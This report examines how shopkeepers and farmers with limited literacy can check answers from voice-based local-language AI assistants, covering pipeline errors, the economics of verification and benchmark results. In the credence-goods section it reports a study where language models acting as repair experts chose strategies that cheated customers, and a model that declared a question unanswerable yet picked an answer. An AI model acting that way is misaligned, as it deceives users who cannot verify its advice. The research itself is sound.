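# Oversight When Users Cannot Easily Check a Local-Language AI Assistant's Answers

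## Who asks, how the assistant answers, and what checking requires

A local-language assistant is an AI system that answers open questions, by text or voice, in a language its users speak every day. Shopkeepers, traders and farmers in East Africa and India now ask them about prices, loans, stock, pests and sprays. In the study of AI, oversight means people checking what a system produces and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. With a chatbot, most of this work falls to the user, which assumes the user can open a source, redo a sum or recognise a bad answer. Many users of local-language assistants can't read the source or can't do the sum, and some hear the answer only once, by phone, and never see it written down.

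### The people who ask

A hypothetical food vendor in Nairobi wants to borrow 5,000 Kenyan shillings through her phone to buy cooking oil in bulk. The lender charges 10% a month, and she asks the assistant what the loan will cost her. If she repays after one month, she owes 5,500 shillings. If she needs three months, and the lender charges interest on the unpaid interest, she owes 6,655. If she will need three months and the assistant answers "5,500", the answer is wrong but sounds correct. She is a microentrepreneur, the owner of a very small business, often with no employees. The term also includes smallholder farmers who sell crops.

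In *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026) use the example of one such farmer, who grows beans in Embu County, Kenya, to explain how their systems run. The rains are late, and she wants to know when to plant. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines another Kenyan farmer, who speaks to an app in Kikuyu and photographs her damaged maize. The app identifies fall armyworm, a destructive caterpillar, and recommends a chemical spray that she can't afford.

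All three women know their own trade well. The vendor knows what a day's sales bring in and which customers pay late, and the bean farmer knows her soil and what grew in it last season. Each woman asks the assistant because there is one thing she doesn't know: how a charge compounds, what a forecast says, or what a pest is called.

Most adults in the countries where much of this research takes place can read at least a little. Kenya's adult literacy rate was 82.9% in 2022, according to Macrotrends' *Kenya Literacy Rate 2000-2025*, which repeats World Bank data. Another aggregator, nomad.watch's *Countries Ranked by Literacy Rate*, lists 78.2% for Tanzania in 2022 and 81.7% for India in 2023, though these figures call for some caution. Rwanda's rate was 76% in 2023/24, ranging from 72% in Southern Province to 91% in the capital, Kigali, according to the National Institute of Statistics of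 Rwanda's *Educational attainment*. The other 24% includes people like Florence Mugeni, a 52-year-old in Rwamagana District who never went to school and can't read public announcements. She was interviewed for The New Times' *New literacy campaign targets 700000 by 2029*.

These rates use a low standard of literacy. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026) explains that they count people who can read and write a simple sentence about their daily life, sometimes based only on self-reports. They don't measure whether someone can follow written health instructions. The Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024) used a more practical test, in which interviewers showed people a typical text message giving a transaction and its cost. Overall, 72.7% could read and interpret it, about ten points below the country's literacy rate. The share was 59.0% among people with only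 primary schooling, and 81.0% of those who never attended school could not read the message.

Numeracy is the ability to use numbers in daily tasks, such as working out a percentage, a dose or a repayment. In the same survey, 80% of adults answered a question about loan interest correctly, as did 47.7% of those without schooling. The Central Bank of Kenya describes the task as calculating the interest on a 1,000-shilling loan at 10%. As printed, however, the question only required respondents to say whether the borrower would repay more than 1,000 shillings, exactly 1,000 or less, which is much easier than calculating 6,655.

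Limited literacy and limited numeracy are separate problems, and the Kenyan figures show roughly how often people have one without the other. Among people without schooling, 47.7% got the interest question right, but only about 19% could read the message. So at least 29% of them understood that a borrower repays more than she borrowed but could not read a text stating a cost. Among people with secondary schooling, 90.2% could read the message and 85.7% got the interest question right, so some could read the message but got the question wrong. Mistakes about credit matter in this population. In 2024, 16.6% of Kenyan borrowers reported defaulting on a loan completely, up from 10.7% in 2021, and the most common way of finding the money to repay was to spend less on food.

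Farmers are supposed to be able to ask an extension worker, a trained adviser, usually paid by the state, who visits or phones them. Pethe puts the ratio at about one per 1,150 farmers in India, where government agents reach only 10% of farm households, and about one per 5,000 in Kenya. *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2025) cites an older Kenyan government figure of one per 1,000. Either the service has shrunk or the two counts cover different staff, but by either count most smallholders never meet an adviser. Farmers with large holdings are also 22 times as likely to see a government officer as farmers with less than a hectare. Dealers in seed, fertiliser and pesticide fill part of the gap, and they earn money from what they recommend.

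### From a spoken question to a spoken answer

The bean farmer's question comes from the Agricultural Information Exchange Platform (AIEP), a Gates Foundation project that Germany's development agency GIZ ran. Five groups of organisations built trial services for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. Many of the intended users read little and had few digital skills, so the builders put a lot of work into voice. People with smartphones could use an app or WhatsApp. Everyone else could use interactive voice response (IVR), an automated telephone service that works on any phone without internet access. Collis and colleagues found phone lines indispensable for reaching women farmers and the elderly.

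The farmer rings the number, hears a short introduction and asks in Swahili, "Ni wakati gani mzuri wa kupanda maharagwe yangu?" (when is the best time to plant my beans?). A speech recognition model turns the recording into Swahili text. Farm vocabulary causes recognition errors even in well-covered languages. A Hindi speaker, for example, may pronounce the English word "mushroom" as something like "mushraum", which one system transcribed as *machchharon*. The translation model rendered that as "mosquitoes", and the system searched for mosquitoes. If the bean farmer mentioned her county, Embu, and the recogniser missed the word, she could get a planting date for another county and would have no transcript showing the error.

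The next step is translation into English, because most AIEP services do their reasoning in English. Farmers in Bihar grow paddy, which Hindi writers spell *dhaan* or *dhan*, and leading translation models sometimes read these spellings as the word for money. The builders had more trouble with Gikuyu (the Kikuyu of Pethe's example). Three AIEP partners collected 275 hours of speech from more than 500 farmers and trained what was then the best available Gikuyu recogniser, but it did much worse when joined to a translation model. Gikuyu has no standard spelling, some recognisers put a different mark over certain vowels than others do, and the English translation changed substantially with the mark.

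Software then classifies the English question as one about beans that needs a weather forecast, and fetches the forecast from an outside provider. Next, the system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model looks up passages in a chosen collection and writes its answer from them. Here the passages are planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya. The AIEP teams mostly drew on a few dozen to a hundred or so sources, largely manuals and guidelines from research institutes and governments, and qualified staff had to vet them by hand. The search can return a passage that is outdated or meant for a different region. It can also find nothing useful, since most good agricultural material exists only in English and much of it omits local crops and conditions.

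Even with the right passage, the model can write something the passage doesn't support. Collis and colleagues write that RAG "is not a full safety mechanism". An answer that agrees with the manual can also be wrong for a farmer's field, because the right advice often depends on things she never mentioned, such as what she grew on the plot before, how much fertiliser she has already put down and what she can afford. When agronomists in Kenya and India wrote test questions for AIEP, they found it hard to come up with non-trivial ones that had a single correct answer regardless of context.

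A translation model turns the English answer into Swahili, a speech synthesiser reads it out, and the farmer hears it five to eight seconds after she asked. An answer that had lost a "not", or a condition such as "if the rain has started", would still reach her in fluent Swahili. Answers over IVR also have to be short, which leaves little room for conditions and less for sources. A synthetic voice tends to deliver a guess in the same tone as a fact, so the tone gives the listener very little indication of how likely the answer is to be right. Researchers use "calibration" for the match between how sure an answer sounds and how often such answers are right.

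Small error rates add up along a chain like this. Suppose each of the six steps (recognition, translation, retrieval, writing, translation back, speech) goes right 95% of the time, and that failures are independent. Then the whole chain goes right 0.95⁶ of the time, or about 74%. The 95% is only illustrative, and measured rates vary with the language and subject. Newer models can take in speech directly, or combine translation and reasoning in languages such as Swahili and Hindi. This removes some of the steps where meaning gets lost, but it may also leave engineers less to inspect afterwards. One reason Collis and colleagues give for keeping RAG is the "paper trail" it leaves. The operator can read the transcript and the retrieved passage, but the farmer gets only the spoken answer.

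### Four ways to check an answer

Overreliance means accepting or acting on an AI answer that is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. A farmer who ignores every answer never overrelies, but she gets nothing from the service. Both definitions depend on whether the answer was right, not on the outcome, because beans planted on the right date can still fail and a bad loan can end well by luck.

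To rely on the assistant appropriately, a user needs some way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. There are roughly four ways to do this, and limited literacy, limited numeracy and voice-only delivery each weaken different ones.

| Way of checking | Limited literacy | Limited numeracy | Voice-only delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with what one knows | Survives | Survives, except for unfamiliar rates and amounts | Survives |
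| Redo the reasoning or sum | Survives in the head, not on paper | Removes the sum; reasoning in words survives | Harder, because the user must remember every figure |
| Consult a source or person | Removes written sources; people remain | Mostly survives | Removes links and citations; people remain |
| Try it on a small scale | Survives | Survives, but measuring the result is harder | Survives |

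Comparing an answer with what one already knows takes almost no effort, and it is the kind of checking these users do best. A farmer who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes knows at once that something has gone wrong, but a planting date that is two weeks off is harder to notice. The Embu farmer called because the rain did not come at its usual time, so she can no longer rely on the experience she would normally use to check the answer.

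Many people who can't read can still redo the sum. The vendor may well work out 10% of 5,000 in her head, as traders do all day, and have trouble only when the interest compounds. But if the assistant just tells her to take the loan, she has no figures to check. The planting date is even harder to check, because it depends on a weather forecast that no farmer could reproduce.

Written sources are mostly out of reach for someone who can't read, and English-language manuals are out of reach for many who can. Other people are the natural substitute. The Central Bank of Kenya found that 51.3% of Kenyan women and 42.4% of men turn to friends and family for financial advice, while 5.0% of adults go to a formal financial institution. A relative can read a lender's message aloud. In Rwanda, 88% of people aged 15 to 24 are literate, compared with 76% of everyone aged 15 and over, so an older woman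 who can't read may have a younger reader at home, though that reader may not know anything about interest or bean varieties. If the assistant answers only by voice, the user has to repeat the answer from memory, and a neighbour can check only what she remembers. Checking an answer takes money, time and effort, and it can be embarrassing, as when a user has to admit to a neighbour that she can't follow a loan message.

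The remaining option is to test the advice on a small scale. A farmer can plant part of the plot now and hold back the rest of the seed, or spray one row, and a vendor can borrow 500 shillings before she borrows 5,000. These tests require no reading. They work best when results come quickly and mistakes do little harm, which suits a new product on a market stall better than most of the questions above. A farmer learns how the beans did only at harvest, long after the planting window has closed, and a dangerous spray is dangerous even on one row. A vendor who repays a small loan on time learns the fee, but not what a large loan costs when it is repaid late.

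## Theory: when checking an answer is worth its cost

If most answers are right, most checks turn out to have been unnecessary, and a user who checked everything would waste a good deal of time and money. A short formula gives the point at which a check starts to pay. Let *p* be the chance, in the user's estimate, that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that her check would catch the error, *L* the loss she avoids by catching it, and *c* the checking cost. On average she gains by checking when

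*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a vendor asks about a loan and a farmer asks about a spray. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, and each would lose 5,000 shillings by acting on a wrong one. (All figures are invented.) The vendor's daughter can read out the lender's message and redo the sum, which costs 50 shillings in airtime and lost sales and would catch four errors in five. That check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × 5,000 = 200 shillings, more than it costs. The farmer can consult only a pesticide dealer a bus ride away. The trip costs 300 shillings, and because the dealer earns money on what he sells, he would catch only one error in five. Her check is worth 50 shillings, so she would lose 250 on average by making the trip.

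A warning that "answers may be wrong" changes only *p*. If it doubles the farmer's estimate to 10%, her check is worth 100 shillings and still costs 300. The bus ride would be worthwhile only if she put the chance of error above 30%. Below that, the warning leaves her to follow the answer unchecked or do without it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes because a person can doubt an answer without being able to check it. Design can change *d* and *c*. If the farmer could ring an agronomist for 20 shillings, and the agronomist caught four errors in five, her check would be worth 200 shillings at the original 5%.

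The farmer who skips the bus ride will act on a wrong answer about one time in twenty, and each time counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by whether the answer was right, because nobody can do so until the right answer is known. They would call it appropriate to rely on an AI whenever a person can expect it to do better than she would alone. By that standard the farmer may be doing nothing wrong, and telling her to be more careful would only send her to the dealer.

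*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) develops a fuller version of the same calculation for employees, who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In this model, catching an error is worth something only if the worker can then do the task correctly, and the effort of redoing it is subtracted. Likewise, if the farmer learns that the recommended spray is wrong but finds the right one only half the time, her *L* is closer to 2,500 shillings than to 5,000. Neither version counts the losses from false alarms, such as when a neighbour talks the vendor out of a good loan.

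In this model, a small difference in the ability to catch errors can change whether someone checks. With *p* at 5%, *L* at 5,000 and *c* at 50, checking is worthwhile only if *d* is above 0.2, so a vendor who would catch 21% of errors should always check, while one who would catch 19% never should. Skilled people can also have a low *d*. When Huang and colleagues fitted their model to one clinician's reading of 38 chest X-ray cases, checking took up about nine-tenths of the time the clinician spent working with the AI, yet the estimated chance of catching an AI error was only 9%. This estimate comes from one person and a strict test, in which a case counted as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts'.

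In the model, a better AI can lower the quality of work from people who are bad at checking, even if nobody is biased or misinformed. This happens because the employer loses more from an error than the worker does. A vendor who bears her own losses has no such conflict of interest, so the model implies that access to an AI can't hurt her on average, provided her estimate of *p* is correct.

### Why fifty good answers mislead

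Her own experience is a poor guide to *p*. Suppose 95% of her questions are routine and 5% are hazardous, and the assistant gets 1% of the routine ones and 20% of the hazardous ones wrong. The overall error rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%, so the chance of fifty correct answers in a row is 0.9805⁵⁰, or about 37%. More than a third of users will therefore see a perfect record over their first fifty questions. On average, only about two of those questions will have been hazardous, and the assistant still has a 20% chance of getting the next hazardous one wrong.

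Suppose every question has 5,000 shillings at stake and the vendor charges 50 shillings for a check. A user who could tell the two kinds of question apart would check only the hazardous ones and gain 37.5 shillings per question asked. A user who knew only the average error rate of 2% would check everything and gain 28 shillings per question. But the check is worth its price only when the error rate is above 1.25%, and a user who has seen no errors and concludes that the true rate is lower than that will check nothing.

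Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats this as a general problem with AI systems: users can learn roughly how good a system is overall, but not how reliable it is on a particular question. He compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, in which the long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. An accuracy test that weights every span equally will therefore make the bridge look safer than it is to walk on.

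Building twice as many supports halves every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Similarly, if a better model halves both error rates in the fifty-answer example, 61% of users will see fifty correct answers in a row, but one in ten hazardous answers will still be wrong. The better model does less damage, but more users will see a perfect record that can mislead them.

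A signal tied to the particular answer would help most. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), some signals of this kind led people to search the web more often when the model was wrong than when it was right, while people who saw no signal checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

### Answers as credence goods

The example so far assumes that the user eventually finds out which answers were wrong, but often she won't. A shopper can judge a tomato by looking at it and a cooked meal by eating it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added a third category, credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Car repair is the usual example. The owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006, *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*).

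An assistant's answers can fall into any of these categories. Some errors show at once, as when "mushrooms" became "mosquitoes", while a loan cost quoted too low shows only when the repayment is due. But if a farmer sprays and the crop survives, she can't tell whether it needed spraying, and if the crop fails, the cause may have been the rain. If users ever notice only one error in five, then with the same error rates as before, 82% of them will get through fifty answers without noticing a mistake.

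Experts seem to act differently when the customer can judge their work. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also be healthier, so unnecessary surgery may not explain the whole gap. The usual protections don't require the customer to become an expert. A warranty makes the mechanic pay if the repair fails, and in many places the doctor who prescribes a drug isn't allowed to sell it.

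These protections target experts who know the right answer and profit from hiding it. A rule against lying doesn't prevent unintentional mistranslations, though making the operator pay for errors might. An operator that sells something does have a motive to mislead, so a pesticide company's assistant would deserve the same suspicion as its dealers. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), language models played the expert in a simulated repair market. Without a liability rule, models dealing with other models consistently chose strategies that would have cheated the customer, but they did so less when their instructions included concern for others.

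A farmer can also use an assistant to check the dealer's advice. *Trust, but Verify* (Kim 2025) models a single seller whose customer can pay to verify a recommendation. If verification costs too much to be worthwhile, the customer gains nothing from the trade. Lowering the cost to a moderate level helps both sides, because the seller has to cut the price of the expensive treatment to get the customer to verify and buy. At zero cost the customer's gain disappears again, but that result depends on one seller setting the price. Kim expects AI tools to supply this cheap second opinion. If the farmer can't judge the assistant either, the second opinion is another credence good, and its *d* is as uncertain as the dealer's.

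### What makes an explanation useful

Having the assistant explain its answer could raise *d*, but most experiments before 2022 found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance, and sometimes increased it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that checking the explanations in those experiments had taken about as much effort as doing the task. They ran five studies with 731 participants, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the proposed path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

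The path made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, because tracing a line is much easier than solving a maze that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. Raising the bonus for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The drawn path lowered *c*, the blue line raised *d* and the bonus raised *L*, and each time behaviour changed as the inequality predicts.

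The written directions are most like what a farmer hears on the phone, a series of steps she has to remember and compare with something else. The good results came from explanations that always exposed the error. But a language model that recommends the wrong spray will usually give a plausible reason, with no error as obvious as a line through a wall. The participants were also native English speakers in the United States, playing for small sums.

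Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They compiled 29 tasks from earlier studies and asked whether people working with an AI and its explanations did better than either the people or the AI alone. The combination did better in all five tasks where the explanation allowed verification, but not in 21 of the other 24. In the remaining three, showing the AI's answer and confidence score was enough without an explanation. This is a strong pattern, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published.

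The evidence needed to verify an answer depends on the question. If the maze task is to find the nearest of three exits, a valid path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest path to all three. Similarly, a vendor who asks which of three lenders is cheapest needs all three totals, because a correct total for the recommended lender doesn't show that the others charge more. A passage from a trusted manual is enough to check how much fertiliser the manual recommends, but not whether to plant this week, because that depends on rain that nobody can be sure of.

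The person checking also needs to know enough to recognise a right answer, and to share a language or a way of calculating with whoever is explaining it. Many of these users therefore cannot rely on English manuals.

### Do people calculate?

Few people calculate whether an answer is worth checking. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional. It points to automation bias, a tendency to defer to a machine's output, and to features of language models that encourage it, such as a confident tone, expert-sounding phrasing and frequent agreement with the user. A farmer who has always deferred to the extension worker may also defer to an AI assistant, and may feel that it is rude to ask someone else to check its advice.

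The inequality can account for some of this. A confident voice lowers *p*, and awkwardness is part of *c*. Ibrahim and colleagues also discuss the possibility that people short of time and attention rely on the AI's answer when a proper check would take too much effort, which is close to a cost-benefit account. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people do this weighing subconsciously. But if every skipped check counts as evidence of some hidden cost, no behaviour could contradict the theory. It makes a testable prediction only when someone measures or changes the costs first and then observes what people do.

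The maze studies did change them, and people responded within a single session, which is hard to explain by fixed habit alone. But the participants had first practised with the AI, and they learned immediately after each maze whether their answer was right. A farmer asking about sprays gets no such practice. Habits can match the inequality reasonably well where mistakes come to light, as when a trader who has been caught out by a bad sum starts checking sums. Where mistakes stay hidden, the user is likely to apply the habit she formed on routine questions.

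The inequality is therefore a more reliable guide to which checks are worth making possible than to who will make them. The farmer facing a 300-shilling bus ride needs a cheaper check on either account. If she acts mostly from habit or deference, she may still not use a cheaper check that she has to think of herself, so building one into the call would be safer. For example, the assistant could repeat the crop and county it recognised and wait for her to confirm them before answering.

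## Tests of answers about money and business

Researchers can measure something close to *p*, the chance that an answer is wrong, by giving AI models questions with known answers and counting the mistakes. Most of these questions about money and business come from exams, and the models receive them as clean typed text.

### Exam questions in English and Hindi

Devane, Nauman and colleagues (2025) collected 74,166 questions from more than 40 kinds of Indian government and professional exams for *BhashaBench V1*. The questions cover finance, agriculture, law and Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. About 71% are in English and 29% in Hindi. Software extracted the questions from PDF exam papers, and experts checked them. More than 90% are multiple choice, with at most four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter right. The smallest model tested scored no better than that on finance.

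Much of the finance part is calculation. Four large models scored as follows:

| Model | English | Hindi | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 74.1% | 64.2% | 10 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 63.7% | 56.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 63.5% | 57.0% | 6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 57.3% | 49.8% | 7 |

Even the best of these models got about a quarter of the easy finance questions wrong. GPT-4o answered 71.0% of the Hindi law questions correctly but only about half of the Hindi finance questions, so doing well on one subject doesn't mean a model will do well on another.

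Some of the gap between the languages may come from the questions themselves. There are more than twice as many English questions as Hindi ones, so the two sets differ in content, and the Hindi questions may be harder. *HinTel-AlignBench* (Chigrupaatii, Kanishka and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using the same questions in both languages. Scores fell by an average of 8.3 points from English to Hindi, and by 5.5 points from English to Telugu, a language of southern India. These questions were about images, not money, but the drops were similar in size to the gap in *BhashaBench V1*, which suggests that most of that gap is due to language.

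How much of the gap remains in late 2026 is unclear, because all of these models are now old and nobody seems to have published scores for the current leading models on the same questions. The gap in Hindi has probably narrowed. *FIND* (Das, Vishal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer set of 18,900 finance questions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati and Tamil, which would allow a fresh comparison. There seems to be no public test of financial questions in Swahili, Kikuyu or any other African language.

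None of these error rates is the *p* that a trader needs. Exams for accountants and civil servants contain much harder questions than most of hers, but they also supply every fact the answer depends on and list the possible answers.

### A loan that loses money

Suppose a merchant borrows 100,000 shillings for 30 days at a flat fee of 11%. These are typical terms for a merchant loan in Tanzania, according to the AEA RCT Registry entry for a trial there, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026). She spends the money on stock and sells it for 108,000. She owes 111,000, so she loses 3,000. Without compounding, the fee is equivalent to about 134% a year (11% × 365/30). To make a profit, she would have to sell the stock for more than 111,000 before the loan is due.

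Any recent model can do the arithmetic for credit card fees and interest, but it is more likely to go wrong in choosing which calculation to do. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,800 questions about the fees, interest and payments in 27 real credit card agreements, mainly from American issuers. They tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The best three got about 79% right when they wrote a short program to do the calculation.

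That score counts any answer within 5% of the correct one as right, which is too generous for a merchant with a thin margin. If the correct answer is a debt of 111,000 shillings, an answer of 106,000 also passes, and it would make the merchant's loss of 3,000 look like a profit of 2,000. When answers had to be within 0.2%, the best score was 72.4%.

Hiray and colleagues then manually reviewed 50 wrong answers from gpt-oss-120b. The model had used the wrong formula or rule in 35 of them, such as simple interest where the contract called for compound interest. It had missed a condition, such as a minimum fee, in 27. Only 7 contained an arithmetic or calendar error. Some answers had more than one fault. One agreement, for example, sets the minimum payment at 2% of the balance or $15, whichever is greater. A cardholder who owes $400, with nothing overdue, must pay $15. A model that leaves out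 the $15 minimum will answer $8, and someone who checks only the multiplication will not find the error.

The assistant could make the same kind of error with the merchant's loan. If it takes 11% to be a yearly rate, it will calculate 30 days' interest as about 900 shillings and conclude that she makes 7,100. The arithmetic would be right, but she would lose 3,000 on the loan.

Questions that required a comparison, such as "which lender is cheaper?", were especially hard for gpt-oss-120b. Its odds of answering them correctly were about 74% lower, other things being equal. The model did better when the question was in the first person, as real users would ask it, than when it described somebody else's credit card.

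### Amounts that change on the way

An assistant that applies the right rule will still give the wrong answer if its speech recognition gets the amount wrong. *SpeakPay* (2026) describes a speech recognition model given extra training on Nepali sentences about payments. The training raised the share of numbers that the model transcribed exactly, from zero to 73.9%. But it still got exactly one number wrong in 25 of the 60 test sentences. It turned 5,000 into 50,000 and 650,000 into 65,000. It also turned 800 into 5,800, perhaps because *rupaiya* (rupees) sounds a little like *paanch* (five). This was a small test of a specialised model, and the best general systems may make fewer of these mistakes.

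Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is roughly the share of words a system gets wrong. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), Google's Gemini had an error rate of 3.1% on Hindi recordings and didn't fail badly on any of them, while another system failed badly on a quarter of them. Even a rate as low as 3.1% can include a serious mistake. If a trader describes her loan in 30 words and the system gets only the amount wrong, the error rate for that sentence is 3.3%.

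Word error rate also counts differences that don't matter. A plain comparison treats "1300" and *terah sau* (Hindi for thirteen hundred) as different words, though *LASER* (2025) told its human annotators to ignore the difference. For five systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, between 14% and 31% of the "wrong" English words were numbers written as digits where the script had words, or the other way round. Measuring how often a system gets amounts wrong requires counting the amounts separately, as *SpeakPay* did.

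Translation adds other risks. Indians count large sums in lakhs (100,000) and crores (10 million). *IIITH-BUT system for IWSLT 2025 low-resource Bhojpuri to Hindi speech translation* (2025) describes a recording in which the speaker says "8 crores 74 lakhs", or 87.4 million, while the matching text has "87.4 lakhs", a tenth of that amount. The mismatch was in the data that researchers used to develop the translation system, not in the system's output. As a result, a system that translated the amount correctly would lose marks.

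If the recogniser transcribes the merchant's expected sale price as 118,000 instead of 108,000, the assistant will correctly calculate a profit of 7,000 from the wrong figure. She can easily catch the error if the assistant repeats the sale price, but not if it gives only the profit.

The finance tests used typed questions, and these speech tests stopped at the transcript or the translation. None of them tested the whole process, such as a trader asking about a loan aloud at a noisy market stall and hearing the answer. The overall error rate could be higher or lower than multiplying the separate rates would suggest, because a good model can sometimes infer from context that the recogniser has made a mistake.

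### Facts the user leaves out

Even when the assistant hears every word correctly, the question may leave out information needed to answer it. If the merchant asks whether the loan is worth taking but doesn't say how long her stock takes to sell, the assistant should ask her.

In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such gaps. They took exam-style finance questions in English and Chinese and rewrote many of them to remove a fact that the answer depended on, such as which accounting standard applies. Then they gave both versions to 15 models.

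General-purpose models scored 8 to 13 points higher on the incomplete English questions than on the complete ones. Each incomplete question still had an official answer, which the models often guessed. The rewriting may also have made some questions easier, so these scores are weak evidence that the models detected the missing information.

A better test replaced the official answer with "none of the above". The five general-purpose models chose this option 65.5% of the time in English but only 39.6% in Chinese. In one example, a question about a bond left out how much its yield would fall. GPT-5.1-mini replied, "I can't answer this question. 20 seems the right answer", and picked 20.

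Choosing "none of the above" doesn't prove that a model has understood the problem. gpt-oss-120b chose it for 89.1% of the English questions, with an average stated confidence of 95.7%, but correctly named the missing fact in only 20.7%. Fin-R1-7B, a small model built for finance, did best of the eight models whose explanations the researchers checked, naming the missing fact 42.5% of the time.

These models had to pick an option and could not ask questions. An assistant in a conversation can ask for a missing fact, and current models may do so more often, but a model has to identify what is missing before it can ask.

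People also differ in what they leave out of their requests. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 requests for advice on spending and investing that 1,000 American adults had written themselves. The advice was mostly sensible and would have led most people to save more and diversify their investments more. But in a simulation of people who followed the advice all their lives, requests written by people with high financial literacy led to about 5% more wealth at age 60 than requests from those with low financial literacy. The difference is modest and may not hold for spoken questions about stock and loans in East Africa. If it does, the people least able to check an answer would also get somewhat less profitable advice because of how they ask.

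### Asking again

A user who doubts an answer can ask the question again, which takes little effort and no reading. This check works only if wrong answers tend to vary and she describes her situation the same way each time.

In a US survey, 41% of households gave a different answer about their willingness to take financial risks when interviewers asked again two years later. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used these answers to test seven models. The researchers took the details of 800 of the households and changed only the answer about risk. For households whose answer had changed, the share of savings the models recommended putting into stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points. When the researchers sent the same prompt twice, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

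So the models were fairly steady, and most of the variation came from the people. Some of it was justified, because a person who wants less risk should usually hold fewer stocks, but people's answers were too unreliable to support such large swings. A merchant's guess about how fast her goods will sell may be just as unreliable. She might guess three weeks on a good day, which makes the loan look safe, and six on a bad day, which would mean a late fee.

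Bakshi and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling the models that the answer was unreliable made some models' advice steadier, but it also raised the advised stock allocation for people who wanted no risk from 4% to 22%. Asking a clarifying question worked better. In a scripted test, the model asked one question and the simulated client corrected the answer, which reduced the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9. When the client instead confirmed that the answer had really changed, the advice still changed with it.

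*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent current models are on tasks that most people find easy. The test has 544 questions in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average chance of getting all four variants right four times each (16 correct answers) was only 85.8%.

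The merchant asks her question once, so the single-try figure is closer to what she needs. The repeated tries show whether asking again would expose a mistake. With the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, it rarely would. Given four tries at the same question, Astra produced a mixture of right and wrong answers only 0.4% of the time. It was wrong on about 2% of single tries, so it mostly repeated its errors, and the merchant would learn almost nothing from getting the same answer twice. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, gave a mixture on about a quarter of the questions. Its users would therefore see more inconsistent answers to warn them of mistakes, but they would also get far more wrong answers.

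These figures probably overstate how often the models fail on ordinary questions, because the test includes only questions that some model had already answered wrongly. Also, nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. On the mathematical and symbolic tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the measure that requires 16 correct answers out of 16, while GPT-6 Luna scored 30.0%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% with a high reasoning setting and 55.1% with a low one. A free phone service that has to reply within seconds may well use a small model or a low setting, so the leading models' scores are of little use in judging the service unless its operator discloses which model and setting it uses.

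### Which wrong answers the merchant could spot

The merchant knows roughly what her stock will sell for, and she can probably take 11% of 100,000 in her head. Suppose she hears one of the following answers about her loan:

| Answer she hears | What went wrong | Could she spot it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You will owe 1,110,000" | An extra zero | Yes, at once |
| "You will owe about 100,900" | The assistant took 11% to be a yearly rate | Yes, if she knows the fee is for the whole loan |
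| "You will make 7,000" | A sale price of 118,000 instead of 108,000 | Only by redoing the whole sum |
| "You will owe 111,000" | She will need 40 days, and the answer leaves out the late fee | Only if she knows there is a late fee |
| "It is cheaper than a bank loan at 20% a year" | The assistant compared a 30-day fee with a yearly rate | Probably not |
| "Yes, take the loan" | The answer has no figures | Only by working it out herself |

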